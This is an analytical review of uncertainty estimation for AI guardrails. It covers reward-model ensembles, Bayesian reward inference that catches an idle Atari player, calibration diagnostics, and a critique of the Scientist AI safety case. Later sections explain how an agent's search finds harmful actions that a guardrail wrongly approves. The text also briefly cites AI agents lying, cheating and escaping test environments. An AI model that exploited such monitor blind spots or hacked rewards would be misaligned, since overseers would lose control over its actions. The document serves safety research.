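Disagreement among an ensemble's members can understate the ensemble's error because it doesn't reflect errors they all share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.5. The members disagree by about 0.5, but the mean of five members has an error of about 1.02, and the mean of a hundred still has an error of about 1.00. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for language models trained on an ensemble of reward models. As the ensemble grows, the language model approaches the one that would be best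 under the members' average reward. If the members have no shared bias, that average is the true reward. Otherwise, the language model learns the bias.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their experiment doesn't show whether approximate inference caused this error. The human data gave little reason to favor lists, so an exact posterior might have included reward functions whose scores don't depend on lists. But if almost every reward function this type of network can easily represent gives lists higher scores, exact inference would have made the same mistake.

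It is also unclear how much of the network ensemble members can share. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three separate output layers and got gold scores similar to those of three full reward models, with fewer computing resources. Yang and colleagues cite another study that found limited improvement from ensembles whose members differed only in the last layer.

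### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model estimates uncertainty from within a single network. Yang and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which takes a trained network and measures how quickly the posterior probability falls as the weights move away from their trained values. It then fits a bell curve with the same curvature. To keep the calculation manageable, they applied it only to a small set of added weights. The result is a predicted reward and a standard deviation for every answer, and the system ranks answers by

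predicted reward − k × standard deviation

or by a version that uses the variance instead.

The test resembled that of Coste and colleagues, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt and a large gold model as the judge. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as the number of answers grew. Penalizing uncertainty gave considerably better gold scores, and the penalty grew as the system selected more extreme answers, as it should. Ensembles also did much better than the single reward model, and adding the Laplace approximation improved them further.

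The penalty worked even though part of the method probably understates the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues combine several reward models as if the models' errors were independent. Under that assumption, five models with a standard deviation of 1 each have a combined standard deviation of 0.45. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the combined standard deviation would be 0.92.

Understating uncertainty by the same factor for every answer does little harm when designers can tune k. If all the standard deviations are half as large as they should be, doubling k corrects for it. Uneven understatement is worse. Suppose an ordinary answer has a predicted reward of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a strange answer has a predicted reward of 8 and a standard deviation of 5. With k = 1, the ordinary answer scores higher, 4 to 3. But if the approximation gives the strange answer a standard deviation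 of only 0.5, the strange answer scores higher for every positive k. The tests with gold models are therefore evidence that the Laplace approximation ranks answers by uncertainty reasonably well, but not that its posteriors have the right width.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that separate randomness in people's preferences from epistemic uncertainty. It proposes one that uses variational inference to update its probability distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations.

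### A robot that doubts its instructions

Robots offer a more direct test of caution, because an observer can see whether the robot drove into danger. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose designer had written a reward function for a world of grass, dirt and targets. The robot then entered a world that also contained lava. A robot that follows the reward function as written may drive through the lava, because the designer never assigned it a penalty.

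The researchers' robot treats the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behavior that the written reward produces in training)

where β reflects how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The training world had no lava, so a true reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it make the written reward equally likely. The evidence leaves the question open, and the posterior keeps both possibilities. The robot draws a sample of reward functions from this posterior and looks for the path that does best under the worst of them.

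Exact inference was infeasible because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward function the designer might have written. One approximation used a finite sample of those reward functions, and the other treated the robot's behavior in training as demonstrations by the designer. When the robot had a sensor reading for each type of terrain, both methods reliably avoided the lava. They also helped when the robot worked from 50 raw measurements. All the methods, including literal obedience, did much worse when a classifier first labeled each square as grass, dirt or target, because some lava squares then looked like targets.

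The robot was much safer when it chose a separate worst-case reward function for each step than when it chose one for the whole path. The researchers suspect that choosing separately made up for errors in the approximate inference. Suppose there are three unfamiliar types of terrain, and each is independently dangerous in a fifth of the reward functions. In a sample of 20 functions, there is a 97% chance that every type is dangerous in at least one function, but only a 15% chance that at least one function marks all three as dangerous. If this explanation is right, a well-designed trigger can work with a sample that would be too small for a simpler one.

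This caution makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even an unexpected pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer instead. They also don't expect the method to work under misspecification, when the true reward is far from every reward the robot considers. The experiment compared two approximations with each other and with literal obedience, so it shows that approximate uncertainty can prevent accidents but not how many more an exact posterior would have prevented.

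### Catching a player that does nothing

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a posterior over rewards could expose reward hacking in Atari games. The method, Bayesian REX, learns what counts as good play from 12 ranked demonstrations, without seeing the score. A neural network first learns to summarize the screen in 64 numbers. The researchers then freeze that part of the network and use Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample weights for those numbers. Sampling 100,000 reward functions this way takes about five minutes on a personal laptop.

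The warning sign is a low 5th percentile of a player's predicted return across the sampled reward functions. In the space shooter Beam Rider, a player that never acts survives until the emulator stops after about 100,000 steps, and scores nothing. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained players, so judging by the average would have rewarded this hack. The 5th percentile exposed it, at −1,557 for the idle player and between 8 and 32 for the other four.

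The same test failed in Seaquest, a submarine game. The idle player again scored nothing, but its 5th percentile was 842, compared with at most 25 for the others. The likely cause was that the demonstrations contained no idle play. Sampling more reward functions would probably not have helped, since nearly all of them rewarded the player for staying alive. Adding one idle clip, ranked below the other demonstrations, lowered the idle player's 5th percentile to −578.

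In the video game Breakout, the strongest warning was a false alarm. A player that scored 401 points had a 5th percentile of −370, far below the idle player's 1.0. None of the demonstrations had scored more than 32 points, so the sampled reward functions assigned different values to such skilled play. Adding two rankings, one for each of these players, corrected both estimates.

Brown and colleagues also calculated the 5th percentile with an ensemble of five networks and with dropout. In the table, "caught" means the warning sign ranked the idle player below all four partly trained players.

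| Game | Bayesian REX | Ensemble of five | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | caught | caught | caught |
| Breakout | below three of the four | caught | missed |
| Enduro | caught | caught | missed |
| Seaquest | missed | caught | missed |
| Space Invaders | caught | caught | caught |

The ensemble has the best record in the table but was also the most prone to false alarms. In Beam Rider, it gave a 5th percentile of −2,295 to a player that actually scored about 5,700 points, and −120 to the weakest of the four partly trained players. A threshold strict enough to stop some hacks would also have stopped some of the best play. The ensemble's average prediction already put the idle player below the weakest player in all five games, so its uncertainty wasn't needed to catch the hack.

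Dropout, which Foong and colleagues had found overconfident between clusters of data, missed the idle player in three games out of five. In Breakout it gave the idle player a 5th percentile of 3,912, when none of the four others had more than 29. The approximation may not be the cause, because dropout and Bayesian REX were tested under different conditions. Bayesian REX used features from several additional training tasks, which the dropout network did not use. The idle player's episodes in Breakout were also much shorter in the Bayesian REX test, at 7,000 steps instead of about 100,000. Bayesian REX is also an approximation, because it ignores uncertainty about every layer but the last.

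Assistants for realistic tasks face many possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies an assistance game, in which a human and an AI work towards a goal that only the human knows. Earlier work had used about ten or fewer reward parameters, but this game has about 10^400 possible goals, so the assistant relies on a neural network to predict the goal. The network acts as an amortized posterior, and it could give too little probability to goals that were rare in training. The assistant's overall helpfulness would not reveal this, since it also depends on how well the assistant plans and models the human.

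### Asking for help and handing over control

Some systems respond to uncertainty by handing control to something simpler and safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a system in which a learning agent controls a simulated machine only while a backup controller could still return the machine to a safe region. A Gaussian process predicts how the machine will move and how uncertain each prediction is. If the estimated chance of recovery is too low, the backup controller takes over.

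Each step is allowed a small probability of failure, and these probabilities add up to a limit on the risk for the whole run. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, the allowance could be 0.001% per step. This avoids the weakness of the exploding-bandit experiment, where modest risks accumulated over many pulls. Goodall and Belardinelli report no safety violations on a range of control tasks. Given the model and its settings, the uncertainty of a Gaussian process's one-step predictions can be calculated exactly, so this result depends less on approximate inference than the others do. But the method requires a backup controller with a known safe region and a well-calibrated model of the machine.

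Such strict limits are very sensitive to a posterior that is too narrow. For a single normally distributed quantity, a correct 99.99% interval misses the true value once in 10,000 cases. If the reported standard deviation is half the correct one, the interval misses about 5% of the time, or roughly 500 times as often. The same error makes a 90% interval miss 41% of the time, which is only about four times as often as it should.

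Classifiers and language models usually have no backup controller and can only decline or ask. When they fail to do so, it is often hard to tell whether approximate inference is the cause. In the bacterial DNA test by Ovadia and colleagues, deferring below 90% confidence would have let many errors through, but the test included unfamiliar classes, so its results combine the effects of approximation and shifted data. The agent guardrails that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2026 missed many dangers despite good overall accuracy, and better inference might not have helped if the guardrails had learned the wrong idea of what is harmful. Conformal methods, which the robot planner KnowNo uses to decide when to ask, set the threshold from held-out cases, so they can be applied without knowing why a model's confidence is wrong.

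None of these studies of reward models, robots and abstention compares an exact posterior with an approximate one using the same trigger. The closest comparison is the ship-propulsion experiment by Foong and colleagues. With exact inference, asking about the most uncertain cases worked much better than asking at random, but with mean-field inference and one hidden layer it worked much worse than random. The models were not quite the same, because the exact method used an infinitely wide network and the approximations used finite ones.

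The exploding bandit would allow a cleaner test. Bengio and colleagues ran their guardrails on it with exact inference, so someone could replace the exact posterior with a mean-field approximation and leave everything else unchanged. If it were clear from the rewards that one of two features matters, but not which one, the approximation would tend to put most of its probability on one of them, and the guardrail might then approve an arm that has only the other.

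## Why a missed trigger raises no alarm, and which tests can reveal it

Suppose a guardrail checks whether two hospital servers can be safely restarted. Someone has traced server A's cables and ruled out any link to patients' monitors, which leaves a 92% chance that it is idle and an 8% chance that it runs backups. Nobody has inspected server B, so it should still have a 2% chance of carrying alarms, but the approximation has dropped that possibility. The guardrail therefore computes the same probabilities for both servers, estimates a risk of 0.11% for each, and approves both restarts. Server B's correct risk is 1.9%, above the 1% limit.

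Nothing in the guardrail's output distinguishes the failure on server B from a correct approval. The opposite error, blocking a harmless restart, is easier to notice because it annoys whoever wanted the restart. People who hear only about false alarms may then loosen the threshold. The failure can also go unnoticed for a long time because restarts like server B's rarely do harm. If the guardrail approved 36 of them, there would be an even chance that none did any harm.

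### When a failure becomes visible

Some failures show up in routine metrics. Guo and colleagues, for example, needed only an ordinary calibration check to find that their large image classifier was overconfident.

Other failures appear only in tests designed to find them. Brown and colleagues would have missed that their learned rewards for Seaquest favored an idle player if they had not thought to score one.

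The remaining failures are discovered only after harm has occurred, if at all. If a guardrail treats recorded harm as actual harm, no test on past data can reveal the error as long as harm was recorded correctly in that data. Once something tampers with the recording, harm may occur without being recorded.

How many failures go unseen until then depends on which tests people run. Statisticians have developed several for approximate posteriors.

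### Scores computed from the method's own draws

The checks that need the least computation use draws from the approximate posterior q. One is the ELBO, which variational inference maximizes anyway. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, point out that its scale has no clear meaning, so nobody can say how high it must be for an approximation to be trustworthy. If q omits the alarm theory but is otherwise exact, the ELBO is only 0.02 nats below its maximum, and the maximum is unknown.

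Another is the effective sample size, which measures how evenly q's draws represent the posterior. Each draw gets a weight:

weight = (prior × likelihood of the draw) / (probability of the draw under q)

effective sample size = (average weight)² / average squared weight

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of draws, is 1 if all the weights are equal and close to 0 if a few draws have nearly all the weight. When q omits the alarm theory but keeps the other two in the right proportion, every draw has the same weight, so the effective sample size is 1. The missing theory would have had an enormous weight, but q never draws it.

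Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond ELBOs*, measured how misleading such scores can be. One of their targets was a mixture of 40 equally likely Gaussian clusters in 50 dimensions, for which the highest possible ELBO is 0. Mean-field inference scored −3.69, or −ln 40, which is the score of an approximation that fits one cluster perfectly and misses the other 39, which hold 97.5% of the probability. Six diffusion-based methods, which turn random noise into samples step by step, did not lose clusters in this way, but they scored between −13 and −185, partly because their ELBO is a looser bound. An engineer choosing by ELBO would therefore have picked mean-field inference.

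Tuning a method by its ELBO can make this worse. Blessing and colleagues found that learning the starting distribution instead of keeping it fixed caused some methods to lose clusters and raised their ELBOs.

Measures that average over the exact posterior, such as the forward KL, are much more sensitive to missing clusters, but the researchers could compute them only for artificial targets. For their seven real problems, they could report only the ELBO.

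Good predictions on held-out data don't reliably show that an approximation is accurate. In one test, Yao and colleagues made the inputs to a classification model more and more correlated. The mean-field approximation got worse, but its score on new data improved because prediction had become easier. It also scored better than the exact posterior.

### Looking at the largest weights

Yao and colleagues proposed a better use of the weights, called Pareto-smoothed importance sampling. If q is too narrow, a few of its draws land in regions that are very unlikely under q but not under the exact posterior, and these draws have huge weights. The method fits a standard curve to the largest weights to estimate a number, k̂, which is higher when those weights are more extreme. Yao and colleagues consider the approximation close to the posterior when k̂ is below 0.5, and imperfect but usable when it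 is between 0.5 and 0.7. Above 0.7, they warn against relying on the approximation.

As the number of draws grows, k̂ for a Gaussian approximation with the right center approaches 1 minus the smallest ratio of reported to exact variance over all weighted sums of the unknowns. In the example of two programs sharing a server's memory, mean-field inference gave the total a tenth of its exact variance, so k̂ approaches 0.9, which is a clear warning.

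Yao and colleagues used 7,129 measurements from each of 72 leukemia samples to classify the cancers. Mean-field inference finished in minutes, but this test gave a k̂ of 9.8, indicating a serious failure. In another problem, stopping the search too early raised k̂ from 0.61 to 4.4.

But an approximation with an acceptable k̂ can still understate uncertainty. The k̂ of 0.61 came from a regression with 100 coefficients, and a separate test by the same researchers showed that the approximation understated their variances. In the off-switch example with a fallible human, the AI stops deferring once its reported standard deviation falls below 58% of the exact one. At that point k̂ would be about 0.66, which is still in the usable range.

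The k̂ diagnostic is even worse at detecting missing clusters. Yao and colleagues give an example in which 80% of the posterior lies in one cluster and 20% in another far away. An approximation that covers only one of them has constant weights, so k̂ is 0, the same value an exact approximation would get. They suggest starting searches from many widely spread points, which can reveal a second cluster if one of the searches lands in it.

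*Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), which estimates distances to exploding stars, also reports that k̂ was of little use for judging its approximations, at least for the distances. It notes that the test becomes less reliable as the number of unknowns grows.

### Simulating cases with known answers

Simulation-based calibration avoids depending on q to find the clusters. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the procedure:

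1. Draw a true value from the prior and simulate data from it.
2. Run the inference method on those data and take, say, nine draws from its posterior.
3. Count how many of the nine draws are below the true value.
4. Repeat many times and plot how often each count from 0 to 9 occurs.

If the inference is exact, all ten counts are equally common. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls outside the range of the nine draws too often, and the plot is U-shaped. For bell-shaped posteriors half as wide as they should be, about 48% of the counts are 0 or 9, instead of 20%. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and biased posteriors produce a slope.

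A method that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes this test, just as it passes a test of expected coverage. The true value and the nine draws all come from the same distribution, so every count is equally likely. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows that the errors cancel across datasets. In its example, the plot was strongly lopsided for datasets with a high average and lopsided the other way for those with a low one.

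Their remedy is to compare a quantity that also depends on the data, usually the likelihood. With this comparison, a handful of simulations was enough to detect a method that returned only the prior. In principle, some quantity of this kind can detect any error, but the one guaranteed to do so is the ratio of the exact posterior to the computed one, and the exact posterior is unknown. Small errors can also take too many simulations to detect. When a method ignored one of 20 data points, the likelihood of the whole dataset showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations.

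Whether the test detects missing correlations also depends on the quantity tested. Modrák and colleagues tested an approximation that gave each of two unknowns the right variance but treated them as independent. It passed when they tested each unknown separately and failed when they tested the sum, the difference or the likelihood. For a guardrail, it therefore makes sense to test the quantity that determines whether harm occurs, such as the total memory the two programs need.

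The table applies these tests to examples from earlier sections. It assumes plenty of draws and, for the two programs, simulated datasets whose posteriors all have the same shape.

| Approximation | Exact risk | Reported risk | k̂ | Calibration test on each unknown | Calibration test on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs, mean-field, reverse KL | 15% | 0.06% | 0.9, warns | warns | warns |
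| Two programs, mean-field, forward KL | 15% | 8% | 0.47, passes | passes | warns |
| Hospital server, alarm theory missing | 1.9% | 0.11% | 0, passes | depends on the prior | not applicable |

Whether simulation-based calibration catches the missing alarm theory depends on how often the simulations make that theory true. If a third of the simulated servers carry alarms, the failure is obvious almost at once. If only one in 10,000 does, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 simulations will include no server with an alarm. More simulations would help, but each one means running the inference again, and *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) calls the added computation substantial. Amortized methods largely avoid it.

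### Random reference points

*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) introduces TARP, a coverage test that needs only draws from the posterior, not its density. For each simulated case, the tester picks a random reference point and finds the share of posterior draws that are closer to that point than the true value is. If the posterior is exact, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

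TARP works with many unknowns. In one experiment, the task was to reconstruct the 256 unknown pixels in the image of a galaxy whose light another galaxy had bent on its way to Earth. With 500 simulations, TARP distinguished an exact sampler from a slightly biased one. In a simpler problem, it detected a bias that Lemos and colleagues had designed so that ordinary coverage tests would miss it.

They also prove that a posterior is exact if it passes the test for every way of choosing reference points from the data, but real tests can try only a few. The prior alone passed when the reference points didn't depend on the data, but failed when they depended on the first observation. The proof also assumes that the approximation gives some probability to everything the exact posterior does, so it doesn't cover an approximation that gives zero probability to a theory the exact posterior still includes.

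Like the other simulation tests, TARP averages over cases. Suppose a method is exact on 99% of simulated cases, but on the other 1% its credible regions never contain the true value. Its 95% regions then have 94.05% coverage, and 5,000 simulations are just about enough to detect the shortfall. If only 0.1% of cases go wrong this way, coverage is 94.9%. The shortfall is then about a third of the typical random error in 5,000 simulations, so the test will probably miss it.

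### Testing the case at hand

A guardrail's users care more about the current case than the average one. The 2025 practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* recommends tests for individual observations, which it calls local diagnostics. One test uses simulations to learn how coverage varies with the data, then predicts the coverage for a particular observation. Another, introduced in *L-C2ST* (2023), trains a classifier to distinguish the approximate posterior from the exact one and applies it to that observation. Both tests are trained on simulated cases, so they have little relevant data when the observation is unlike most of those cases.

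Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, instead run simulation-based calibration only with parameter values that are plausible given the observed data. This concentrates the testing where it matters, but if the values come from a posterior that has dropped a theory, the test never simulates that theory. A variant in *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) also includes nearby values that may have received too little probability. It would still miss a theory far from everything the approximation covers, and a failed test doesn't identify the cause.

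### Long reference runs on small problems

The most direct test is to recompute the posterior with a slow, accurate method and compare the two results. In the leukemia problem, hours of Markov chain Monte Carlo showed that k̂ was high because the exact distribution of one unknown had two peaks and mean-field inference had found only one.

Such a comparison can check the estimated risk, which is the quantity that matters, on the case in question. But the slow method can also miss a cluster, since a chain that moves in small steps may never cross the improbable region between two clusters. The usual checks on Markov chains don't rule this out because, as Lemos and colleagues note, they assess the diversity of the samples and don't directly guarantee that the samples come from the right posterior.

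Success on small problems is also weak evidence of success on large ones. Blessing and colleagues tested several methods on mixtures. In two dimensions, all of them except mean-field inference found every cluster, but in 50 and 200 dimensions only the diffusion-based methods avoided losing clusters. For the methods that failed only in the higher dimensions, checking against an exact answer in two dimensions would have given a team no warning.

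### How many clean tests are enough

Even if testers could recognize every miss, they might need many tests to find one. Suppose a guardrail misses a fraction m of the dangerous actions it should block. The probability that n independent tests on such actions reveal no miss is (1 − m)^n. To rule out a miss rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5% when m is 0.0001, which takes about 30,000 tests without a miss. If one test reveals a miss, the total required rises to about 47,000.

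Only tests that include dangerous actions can reveal a missed trigger. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, a random sample would need about 3 billion actions to include 30,000 dangerous ones. Testers would have to construct most of the cases themselves, and the result would apply only to dangers like those they had thought of. If each case needed a three-hour reference run to establish the correct risk, the 30,000 runs would take about ten years on one machine.

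The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 30,000 cases are 300 scenarios with 100 variants each, and the guardrail either catches every variant of a scenario or misses them all. The testers then have 300 independent results, which rule out only miss rates above about 1%.

Tests provide more information if they record the estimated risk as well as whether the guardrail blocked the action. A guardrail with a 1% limit that rates every dangerous test action above 50% is more reassuring than one whose estimates are often just over 1%. But drawing a conclusion about one case in 10,000 from these estimates requires assuming how they are distributed in the extremes, where there are no data. A lost theory breaks any smooth pattern in the estimates, because the estimated risk drops at once from high to almost none.

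### How search finds the guardrail's mistakes

In deployment, the agent rather than a tester chooses which actions the guardrail checks. If the agent looks for valuable actions that will be approved, it will tend to find ones whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

Suppose several harmful actions each carry a 5% risk. The guardrail's estimates are right on average on a logarithmic scale but typically off by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, the estimate for any one of these actions has about a 1% chance of falling below the 1% limit, which would get the action approved. If an agent proposes 100 such actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

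The effect is strongest when harmful actions are the most profitable. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the guardrail approves 1% of the harmful ones and 95% of the others. On average, 1 harmful action and 855 harmless ones get through. An agent picking among these at random would choose a harmful one about 0.1% of the time. If every harmful action pays more than every harmless one, an agent that picks the most profitable approved action will choose a harmful one 63% of the time, with the same guardrail error rates.

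The exploding bandit of Bengio and colleagues had this feature. If blocked actions receive no reward during training, training will favor actions the guardrail approves, even if the agent doesn't model the guardrail or intend to deceive it.

To keep the chance of any miss in 100 independent harmful proposals below 1%, the miss rate per proposal must be about 1 in 10,000. Establishing that rate would take 30,000 tests without a miss. The tests would have to include the kinds of action that the agent's search finds, because a miss rate measured on other dangerous actions could be far too low.

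The 63% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If the guardrail makes the same error on all 100 proposals, for example because they are rewordings of one server restart, either all of them pass or none do, and the chance that any passes stays at 1%. If the proposals fall into ten groups with the same error within each group, the chance is about 10%. The average number of approvals is one in every case, so shared errors make it less likely that any proposal passes, but more proposals pass when one does. If the guardrail has lost the alarm theory, an agent doesn't need to search, because its first proposal to restart such a server will pass.

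Selection also has little effect if the agent doesn't search for actions the guardrail will approve. If the agent chooses an action without regard to the guardrail, proposes it once and stops if refused, each harmful proposal has a 1% chance of approval, however many alternatives the agent considered.

An agent that finds a harmful action the system will approve by proposing one after another leaves evidence. If each proposal had a 1% chance of approval, the agent would receive 99 refusals on average before its first approval, and anyone reading the log could see them. But an agent that had learned in training which harmful actions get approved could propose one of those straight away, and the log would show a single approval.

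## The Scientist AI safety case and its treatment of approximation error

Scientist AI, the predictor without goals that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, would be a guardrail whose safety depends on an approximate posterior. In July 2026 its developers published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe under stated assumptions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the full argument, and *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarizes it in an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit that develops Scientist AI.

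The Scientist AI safety case is motivated by the concern that ordinary training can give an AI goals nobody chose. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio offers this as an explanation for recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. These systems first learn to imitate text written by people pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever completes a task or wins approval, which can include flattery and deception.

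### A Predictor, an Explainer and a guardrail

The system's core is the Predictor, a network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training moves its answers towards the exact posterior for a fixed dataset, and never rewards it for what happens after people use an answer. The dataset separates facts, such as measurements, from claims. If a supplier says that a server is idle, the dataset records only that the supplier said so, and the Predictor estimates how likely the claim is to be true. The developers would train the Predictor from scratch rather than from an existing language model.

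Averaging over every possible explanation would take too much computation, so a second component, the Explainer, proposes a few hidden facts that might matter. For a server restart, it might propose that the server is connected to patients' monitors and that the monitors have a backup line. The Predictor estimates how likely these are, and the system averages the risk over several such sets of proposals. The average leaves out any connection that the Explainer never proposes and the Predictor hasn't learned to consider.

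The guardrail estimates the probability of harm twice, once assuming that the system releases an answer and once assuming that it withholds the answer. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set limit or more. For example, an increase in risk from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70. Separate code that people can audit handles any actions, such as running a search.

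The guardrail in the 2025 proposal also accounts for ambiguity in safety rules. It estimates the probability that an action breaks a rule under at least one of several plausible readings.

### From avoiding overconfidence to approaching the posterior

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that approximating Bayesian predictions "avoids making over-confident predictions", because the training objective pushes the system to cover every plausible explanation. But the objective doesn't guarantee that the system will find them all.

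In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how training can fall short. The system may miss some theories. They compare its search to that of a visually impaired person looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, who could guess where to look from the mountains already found but could never be sure that none were left. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least evaluates those. The system may also find the right theory but get the details slightly wrong. To handle this, they suggest putting a confidence interval around each risk estimate and using a stricter threshold when the system is unsure. They call the uncertainty that more computation would remove "computational uncertainty". They caution that methods for sampling theories, including GFlowNets, have so far worked only in narrow domains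 and with networks much smaller than the leading models.

Bengio is more confident in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project. He says people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, because it may withhold knowledge but will not lie. Honesty alone doesn't justify that trust, since an honest system that has lost a theory would still report its mistaken confidence. The 2026 safety case treats accuracy as a separate question and claims it only in the limit of enough data and computation.

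### Epistemic caution

The researchers define the kind of overconfidence they want to rule out. For a small number ρ, the Predictor fails on a query in either of two cases:

- It gives a probability below ρ/2 when the exact posterior is above ρ.
- It gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the exact posterior is below 1 − ρ.

The Predictor has "epistemic caution" if, for every value of ρ, the share of such failures among the queries it receives in use shrinks to zero as training continues. In the hospital example, the exact risk of restarting the server was 1.9%, and the estimate without the alarm theory was 0.11%. With ρ at 1%, this error is a failure because the exact risk is above 1% and the estimate is below 0.5%. It wouldn't count as one with ρ at 2%, because the exact risk is below that threshold.

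The proof that the Predictor becomes cautious assumes that, as training continues, the Predictor's error falls below some bound δ on all but a vanishing share of queries, and that δ shrinks to zero. Every failure of caution involves an error of more than ρ/2. Once δ is smaller than ρ/2, failures can occur only on queries where the error exceeds δ, and the share of those queries vanishes.

The proof therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption. Part of that assumption is now that training finds every important theory, which the 2025 paper left as an open question. The proof also gives no estimate of how much training is enough.

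Even if the assumption holds, it limits only the share of queries that go wrong. The researchers acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on rare queries, much as well-established scientific theories fail when experiments reach untested conditions. A guardrail has to work in those conditions. If one query in 100,000 concerns a server that might carry alarms, the Predictor could be wrong about every such server and still fail on only 0.001% of queries. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve could make such queries much more common, so the assumption would have to hold for the queries the agent chooses.

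### A safety margin that works poorly for small risks

The safety case uses a margin to allow for the remaining error. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.2 percentage points, a guardrail can keep the exact risk below 1% by approving only actions with an estimated risk below 0.8%. This works except on the few queries where the error exceeds the bound.

The researchers use the margin to help answer the objection that nobody should trust an approximate posterior. They say that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit, that averaging over the Explainer's proposals reduces the error, and that margins can cover the rest. If uncertainty is still large in a safety-critical case, the system should abstain. But designers need to know the size of the error to set the margin, and the researchers leave measuring it to future work.

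A margin in percentage points is also of little use for small risks. If the limit is 1% and the estimate could be off by 1 percentage point, no estimate would be low enough to approve. The problem is worse for a guardrail that works in log-odds, as this one does. The table shows three errors that are almost the same size in probability.

| Exact risk | Estimated risk | Error in probability | Error in log-odds |
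|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00099 | 4.6 |

Suppose the exact risk of harm is 0.001 if the system releases an answer and 0.00001 if it withholds it. Releasing the answer then raises the log-odds of harm by 4.6. A Predictor that estimates 0.00001 in both cases is off by less than 0.001 each time, but its estimates show no increase. A guardrail that allows the log-odds to rise by up to 1, or the odds by about 2.7-fold, would therefore release an answer that makes harm 100 times as likely. To rule out an increase above the limit when both estimates are 0.00001, the designers would need to know that each estimate is accurate to within about 0.0000046.

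If the assumed convergence holds, the error in log-odds also shrinks for any fixed risk above zero. But the smaller the risk, the more accurate the Predictor has to be before the log-odds error becomes small.

The safety case also sets a floor under the probabilities, because the log-odds of zero are infinite. With a floor of 0.001, both risks in this example would count as 0.001, so even a perfect Predictor would show no increase. A lower floor would reveal the difference, but the guardrail would then depend on accurate estimates of very small risks.

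### The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare

LawZero says the safety case addresses one risk, that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals, and is not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, larger agents built on the Predictor, or one-off honest mistakes, including those caused by limited data or computation. It concerns patterns of error that together let a harmful plan succeed.

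The researchers call a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, over the whole period of use, by more than an acceptable amount. They judge this by the exact posterior. They then group Predictors by training loss and prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If one in a billion were dangerous at every level of loss and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

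The proof is simple algebra, so the conclusion depends on whether C and R are small. The researchers say neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so training could favor dangerous Predictors only by accident. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many errors that fit together.

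To illustrate this, they imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 safety-critical turns in each user's conversations. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. The researchers stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

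Even accurate risk estimates for single answers would not guarantee safety, because small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds of harm. If the guardrail allows an increase of up to 0.1 per answer, it releases all of them, and a starting risk of one in a million rises to about 2%. The safety case therefore includes a separate assumption that a guardrail with the exact posterior would be safe over the whole period, and a suggestion to divide a total risk budget among the answers.

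### Errors with a common cause

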